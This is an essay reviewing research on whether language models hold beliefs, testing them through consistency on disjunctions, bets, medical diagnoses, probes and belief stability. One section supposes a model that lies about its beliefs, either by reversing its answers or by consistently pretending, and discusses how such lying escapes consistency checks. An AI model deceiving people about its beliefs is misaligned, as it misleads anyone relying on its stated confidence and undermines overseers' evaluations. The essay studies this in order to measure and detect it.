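On a behavioural view, a system has a belief if attributing the belief to it predicts its behaviour well enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a version of this view that Goldstein and Lederman call interpretationist. The best argument for it is that people have no better evidence about each other's beliefs. We conclude that a friend expects rain without examining her brain, because she says so, takes an umbrella and cancels the picnic.

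Consistent answers are only a small part of the behaviour associated with belief. Suppose a program answers yes to a simple claim if the sentence has an even number of letters, answers no otherwise, and works out "and", "or" and "not" from truth tables. Its answers about A, B and "A or B" can never contradict each other, but nobody would say it believes any of them. A defender of the behavioural view can reply that the program's answers don't help predict anything else it does, and that they can change when someone rewords a claim. This is a good reply, but a defender who gives it accepts that logical consistency isn't enough to show belief.

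Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. A researcher can learn which of two events a person thinks likelier by offering a dollar on either one, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can read and change every number inside a model whose weights are public. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, and they propose four criteria for calling it belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

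- Accuracy: it marks claims correctly on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, gives reworded claims the same verdict, and works for logical combinations of claims as well as simple ones.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

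They argue that all four conditions are needed because something other than a belief can meet any one of them alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy only. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. A representation can meet the coherence condition while tracking "most Westerners believe this" or "this is true in some other possible world" instead of truth.

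Disjunctions can reveal that a model's answers track majority opinion rather than its own beliefs. Suppose a third of people expect rain only in Lisbon, a third only in Oslo, and a third in neither. Most people then reject "it will rain in Lisbon" and most reject "it will rain in Oslo", but most accept "it will rain in Lisbon or Oslo". Majority opinion therefore breaks the truth table for "or", even though each person is consistent. No set of logical checks can reveal that the answers track truth in another possible world, such as one where it rains only in Oslo, because those answers would be consistent for every combination of claims. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures to stay approximately coherent even across a wider range of sentences, so they don't try to fix the problem by adding more checks.

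The main reply to Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal is that many theories of belief don't require a single internal representation. A model might keep track of truth one way for cities and another way for medicine, and act sensibly on both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this but defend uniformity on practical grounds, since researchers couldn't use a representation they had to find again for each subject. So a model that lacks uniformity could still have beliefs, though they may be hard to measure.

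Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether a model ought to be consistent at all. They argue that a false belief is defective, but imagining something false is not. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states serve that purpose, and people's writing is full of contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs and that coherence norms don't apply to it, so its contradictions aren't irrational. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, and so can training on text selected for being true. If a model's internal states come to aim at truth, they can be beliefs, and they should be logically consistent and probabilistically coherent. The argument for probabilistic coherence uses James Joyce's theorem that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to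 the truth whatever happens. This theorem is similar to the one behind the repair of forecasts.

Herrmann and Levinstein object to arguments that infer how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people also form true beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues can accept that a text predictor might contain an accurate model of the world, but they argue that an error in that model would count as a fault only if it made the predictions worse. They acknowledge a similar gap in their own positive case, since human raters reward what they think is true, which isn't always what is true.

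Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, ask whether any rational agent could hold the probabilities a model states and still make the choices it makes. They set aside the question of what the model really believes. Their approach is useful because a model can clearly fail the test, and because the test concerns what matters to someone who relies on the model's numbers. But passing it doesn't establish much. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that states random probabilities and chooses at random would pass their main test. The method can therefore only rule out that a stated probability is a rational agent's credence.

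### Consistent answers without a settled view

A model may work out its answer to "A or B" only when asked, without ever having represented the disjunction before. That doesn't count against its having beliefs about A and B, since people also accept countless disjunctions they have never considered. But it matters how the model gets its answer. If it settles on a yes or no for A and for B and then applies the truth table, it can't express confidence in the disjunction without accepting one of the parts. In a lottery with a guaranteed winner, it would answer no for each ticket and so wrongly deny that any ticket will win. If all three questions come in one conversation, even a model that guessed about A and B could be consistent, because it can use its earlier answers to answer the third question.

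Experiments on Moore's paradox, another puzzle about belief, suggest that models do sometimes get the right answer from a recalled rule. The paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, is that a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in *Assertion and Belief* and found that they largely recognised the oddity. The models were also much more willing to accept the sentence when the speaker was only reading its first half aloud from a worksheet. With reasoning on, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence.

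Zheng and colleagues then asked the models which sentences a speaker could use in each of several situations and, separately, which situations a speaker could be in when using each sentence. The two sets of answers should have matched if the models had been reasoning about what the speaker believed, but they didn't. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning. A model could likewise pass a test on disjunctions by applying a learned rule for "or", which gives the right combination of answers even if the model's answers about A and B are arbitrary.

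A model that is pretending can also give consistent answers, but only if it pretends carefully. Suppose a model believes that it will rain in Lisbon but not in Oslo, and reverses every answer. Its honest answers about Lisbon, Oslo and "at least one of the two" would be yes, no and yes, so it answers no, yes and no, which is a contradiction. A test with negations would not detect this lie, because reversed answers to A and "not A" are still opposites. Reversed probabilities are inconsistent in the same way. If a model reports 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 in place of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, its probability for the disjunction is lower than its probability for either part.

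A model that lies consistently is much harder to catch. If it pretends that it will rain only in Oslo, it answers no, yes, yes, and it can answer every related question as if that were true. Hofweber and colleagues say that their way of measuring credence, which relies on a model's answers, won't work for models that lie. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* also treats a model's reports about itself as unreliable, which is one reason to look for beliefs in the model's activations.

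A model may also answer consistently because someone trained it on the checks. A good score on the same check then mainly shows that the training worked. Dragonevskiy's penalty nearly eliminated incoherence about negations without making answers about "A and B" any more coherent, and enforcing consistency has often failed to make forecasts more accurate. Testing the model on an equivalent claim in a form left out of training would be more informative. For example, a model trained on "it will rain in at least one of the two cities" should give the same answer to "the two cities won't both stay dry".

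### Inconsistent answers from orderly information

A model can also contradict itself when its underlying information is consistent. Random sampling can cause this, as in the earlier example of a model that reasons to a firm yes or no each time. The method used to read out its answers can also cause it, as with Qwen's first-word probabilities.

To avoid one source of distortion, Hofweber and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of all the ways a model might assent to a claim, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more", doing the same for dissent, and then rescaling the two totals as one would with "yes" and "no" alone. They consider whether what counts as assent could depend on the claim, but doubt that there are plausible cases. Disjunctions seem to provide one. If someone asks whether it will rain in Lisbon or Oslo, the reply "Lisbon" implies that the disjunction is true,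 but it wouldn't count as assent to most other claims. Leaving out such replies would make the model's credence in the disjunction look lower than it is.

Even genuine inconsistency in a model's answers may come from accurately reproducing contradictory training text, as Dragonevskiy also argued. To distinguish this from a failure to be coherent, researchers would have to control how contradictory the text is. In related work, Hase and colleagues trained a new model on partly artificial text for this purpose, and its probabilities appeared to track the amount of contradiction in the text. This suggests that some of the incoherence in ordinary models comes from their training text.

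### Bets and diagnoses

If a stated probability is a belief, it should help explain what the model chooses. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this using open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether one of three AI companies will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers measured the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then gave each model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its own beliefs.

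If a model gives an event a 60 percent chance and the market gives it 50, the model should bet that the event will happen. No model, in any setting, bet on the side favored by its own stated confidence more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models did so less than half the time. A model might revise its estimate after learning the market's probability, but if it moves only part of the way from 60 towards 50, it should still bet on the same side. The bets were not simply random, and something other than the stated confidence seems to have guided them. Each model mostly bet on the same side when Pal and colleagues changed how it should value money, and most of the models bet correctly on artificial cases such as a fair coin.

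Yamin and colleagues ran a more careful test on four medical diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They drew 200 cases for each task and repeated each case five times. In one session, the model read the evidence and gave the probability of a condition. In another, it read the same evidence and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or declined to decide.

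The main test compares patients to whom the model gives the same probability of heart disease. Suppose it gives several patients a 30 percent chance, and some of them turn out to have the disease. If the model diagnosed the disease more often in those patients than in the others, its choices must have drawn on information that the 30 percent left out. If the stated probability left nothing out, a researcher who knew it couldn't predict the model's choices any better by also learning who was ill. The table shows how much learning this did improve the predictions, as a percentage reduction in error.

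| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Crying | 14.8 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fever | 12.7 | 4.7 | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| Diabetes | 2.8 | 0.2 | −2.4 | 12.3 |

All sixteen combinations of model and task also failed the test on a separate statistical measure. The size of the failures is less certain because the two measures sometimes disagree. For example, Llama's failure on the crying task was the worst on the statistical measure, but the table shows almost no failure there. More reasoning reduced GPT-5's figure on every task.

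Noise could explain some of these failures. Suppose a model has a stable credence that guides its diagnosis, but the number it writes varies around that credence between sessions. The diagnosis will then contain information that the written number lacks, and the model will fail the test even though its beliefs and choices agree. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the written probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

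Other results were better. As the stated probability of a condition rises, a model should become more likely to diagnose it and less likely to rule it out. Fifteen of the sixteen combinations showed no significant departure from this pattern, and GPT-5 with high reasoning showed none even when the comparison included declining to decide.

Yamin and colleagues also ran one test of probabilistic coherence, the closest thing to a test of disjunctions in these studies of choices. As Potash did with careful and careless sources, they compared a probability the model gave directly with the sum it should equal, taken over mutually exclusive cases (here, ranges of some patient attribute). The gap between the two was generally much larger for the language models than for a simple statistical model. Language models that did well on the tests of choice were not reliably better at this one. A model's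 stated probabilities can therefore predict its decisions fairly well even when they don't sum correctly.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for noise by assuming that no single answer reveals a model's belief exactly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment will produce the higher result. For each case, they asked sixteen questions in different prompts. One asked for a probability, two for a rougher estimate, and thirteen for a decision.

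Twelve of the decisions were four problems, each presented in three ways. For example, a model might be told that it should act if the probability of the event is above one third, that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Someone who maximises the average result should act in all three cases exactly when their credence is above one third.

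Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all sixteen answers with a single number *z* for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they fitted two constants, α and β, to the formula

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *x* is the logarithm of *x* / (1 − *x*). Under the formula, a model is more likely to act when *z* is higher, and its threshold for a decision is the value of *z* at which it acts half the time. If β is 2 and α is 1.39, the threshold is one third.

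Smolin and Wilder tested the account by inferring *z* from some of a model's answers and using it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. The predictions stayed accurate for a kind of decision or a domain that they had left out when fitting the formula. Using two numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single written probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

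Weaker models were less predictable, and their thresholds depended on how Smolin and Wilder described the problem. Many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another form. This could be caution about betting, which isn't necessarily irrational. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder show. The evidence that mismatches are shrinking comes from the trend within their own results, where more capable models came closer to acting on a single stable number. Comparing their study with the one by Pal and colleagues wouldn't prove it, because the tasks differ too much.

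A model with coherent credences could still say yes to A and no to "A or B" if its threshold for saying yes shifted between the two questions. Smolin and Wilder show that thresholds in weaker models move when only the description changes, though they did not test whether adding "or" moves them.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the models have beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A hospital's risk calculator also turns a patient's data into one number and compares it with a threshold. But the calculator can't apply that method to a game of Werewolf or a newly worded bet, so the successful predictions in new domains are the strongest part of their case.

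In another of their experiments, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about a case five separate times without committing to a number, then gave several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. To that extent, the belief belongs to the conversation rather than to the model as a whole. Inconsistent answers from three fresh conversations may therefore be like the answers of three people who have read the same books but thought about the question separately.

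### What a bet on "A or B" would add

Each of these studies of choices tested one event at a time. None gave a model a choice that depends on whether at least one of two things is true. Such choices are common. For example, a doctor who is unwilling to diagnose either of two infections may still prescribe a drug that treats both.

A researcher can easily set up such a choice without the word "or" by offering bets and listing what a ticket pays in each outcome. The last column of the table gives the most that someone with the usual credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 should pay for a ticket.

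| Ticket | Rain in both | Lisbon only | Oslo only | Neither | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | $1 | $1 | $0 | $0 | $0.40 |
| Oslo | $1 | $0 | $1 | $0 | $0.40 |
| Both | $1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| At least one | $1 | $1 | $1 | $0 | $0.70 |

At 50 cents each, this person refuses the Lisbon ticket and the Oslo ticket but buys the ticket for at least one of the two cities. The pattern "no, no, yes" is sensible here. A model that accepts a disjunction only when it accepts one of the parts would refuse all three tickets. The bet can therefore reveal whether a model combines its uncertainty about the two cities, which a verbal yes doesn't show.

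Using bets also makes the other inconsistent pattern harder to excuse. The "at least one city" ticket pays whenever the Lisbon ticket does, and sometimes when it doesn't. A model that pays 50 cents for the Lisbon ticket but refuses the "at least one city" ticket at the same price has chosen the worse ticket, however it understands "or".

Smolin and Wilder's method would extend easily to this case, with three numbers instead of one. The researcher could offer the first three tickets in the table at various prices, estimate the model's credences from its choices, and predict what it will pay for the fourth. A correct prediction would be better evidence of a unified view of the weather than consistent yes-or-no answers, because the model would have to get the amount right. The researcher would need to describe all the tickets in the same format, since weaker models change their thresholds when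 the description changes.

A model that consistently answers as if it held beliefs it doesn't hold could bet the same way, particularly if the bets are imaginary. Researchers would still have to examine the model's internals to rule that out.

### Attention heads and the four criteria

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on single attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones.

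The large models did well on accuracy. They also met the criterion of use, because shifting the activations along the direction a probe had found reliably changed what the models did. For uniformity, training on varied data produced truth directions that agreed across subjects, which is a weaker result than a probe trained on one subject working on all the others. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays in a system.

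Of the four criteria, disjunctions test coherence most directly, and the models did least well on coherence. The abstract reports no separate result for disjunctions, but Herrmann and Levinstein's definition covers them because it requires a representation to work for logical combinations.

The strength of the evidence that a model uses a representation depends on which behaviour changes. If a shift towards "false" only makes the model write "false" more often, the probe may have found a direction that controls the answer word. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test, in which a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it recommends the newspaper, the representation has affected a decision even though nobody asked directly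 whether umbrellas keep people dry. The earlier proposal to shift the activations for A and watch the probe's score for "A or B" could become a test of this kind if researchers instead measured how much the model would pay for the ticket on at least one city.

### Beliefs that survive new information

Two people can be equally confident in a claim even if one would give it up much more easily. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure this difference in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They build on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's proposal that confidence in a belief must stay above the threshold for belief when the believer supposes any other claim they don't disbelieve. They score a belief's stability as the share of those other claims that leave confidence above the threshold. For example, suppose a model believes P and there are 200 other claims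 it doesn't disbelieve. If supposing any one of 150 of those claims leaves its confidence in P above the threshold, and supposing any one of the other 50 doesn't, the belief's stability is 0.75.

They estimated the probabilities with a probe that classifies a statement as true, false or neither, with "neither" meaning suspended judgement. To find the probability of P given another claim x, they had the model read "Given x, P" and applied a probe to that sentence. They tested twelve models on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, at 0.88 in the typical model, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. How strongly a model held a belief accounted for less than half of the variation in how stable the belief was.

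The probabilities behind these scores were almost never exactly coherent. For every model and subject, at most 0.21 percent of the pairs of claims passed every test. But the typical correction needed was small, from 1.5 percentage points for cities to 6.2 for words.

Dies and colleagues tested whether stability matters for behaviour by pairing beliefs of similar strength but different stability, then challenging each model three times in conversation. The model's confidence in its first answer moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. This is suggestive, but the individual results are imprecise, as the 95 percent interval for the difference lay wholly above zero in only 11 combinations and wholly below it in one. The measure also counts any movement, including a rise in confidence, so it doesn't show that the model gave up its less stable beliefs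 more often.

None of the statements was a disjunction, although a measure of stability could be especially useful for disjunctions. Everyone in the earlier table had a credence of 0.7 in "A or B", but their credence in it after learning that A was false ranged from 0 to 0.7. A probe for "Given that it won't rain in Lisbon, it will rain in Lisbon or Oslo" would help show whether a model's confidence in the disjunction depends entirely on Lisbon.

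Leitgeb's condition also gives a stricter verdict on the pattern "no, no, yes" than a simple threshold does. Suppose someone believes "A or B", believes that A is false and believes that B is false. On the threshold view, their credences can be coherent if the threshold is no higher than two thirds. But now let them suppose that "A or B" is true, which they believe anyway. With *p*, *q* and *r* again standing for rain in both cities, in Lisbon only and in Oslo only:

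- P(not A, given "A or B") = *r* / (*p* + *q* + *r*)
- P(not B, given "A or B") = *q* / (*p* + *q* + *r*)

If at least one of two statements is true, the probability that the first is false and the probability that the second is false add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no higher than one half. If the threshold is one half or more, at least one of the two disbeliefs fails Leitgeb's condition. In the three-ticket lottery, both fail. The chance that ticket 1 loses is two thirds, but it drops to one half if we suppose that ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins, and the same is true of ticket 2.

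Leitgeb's condition still allows suspended judgement about which part of a disjunction is true. Someone who is certain of the disjunction but has no idea which part is true can believe the disjunction as stably as possible.
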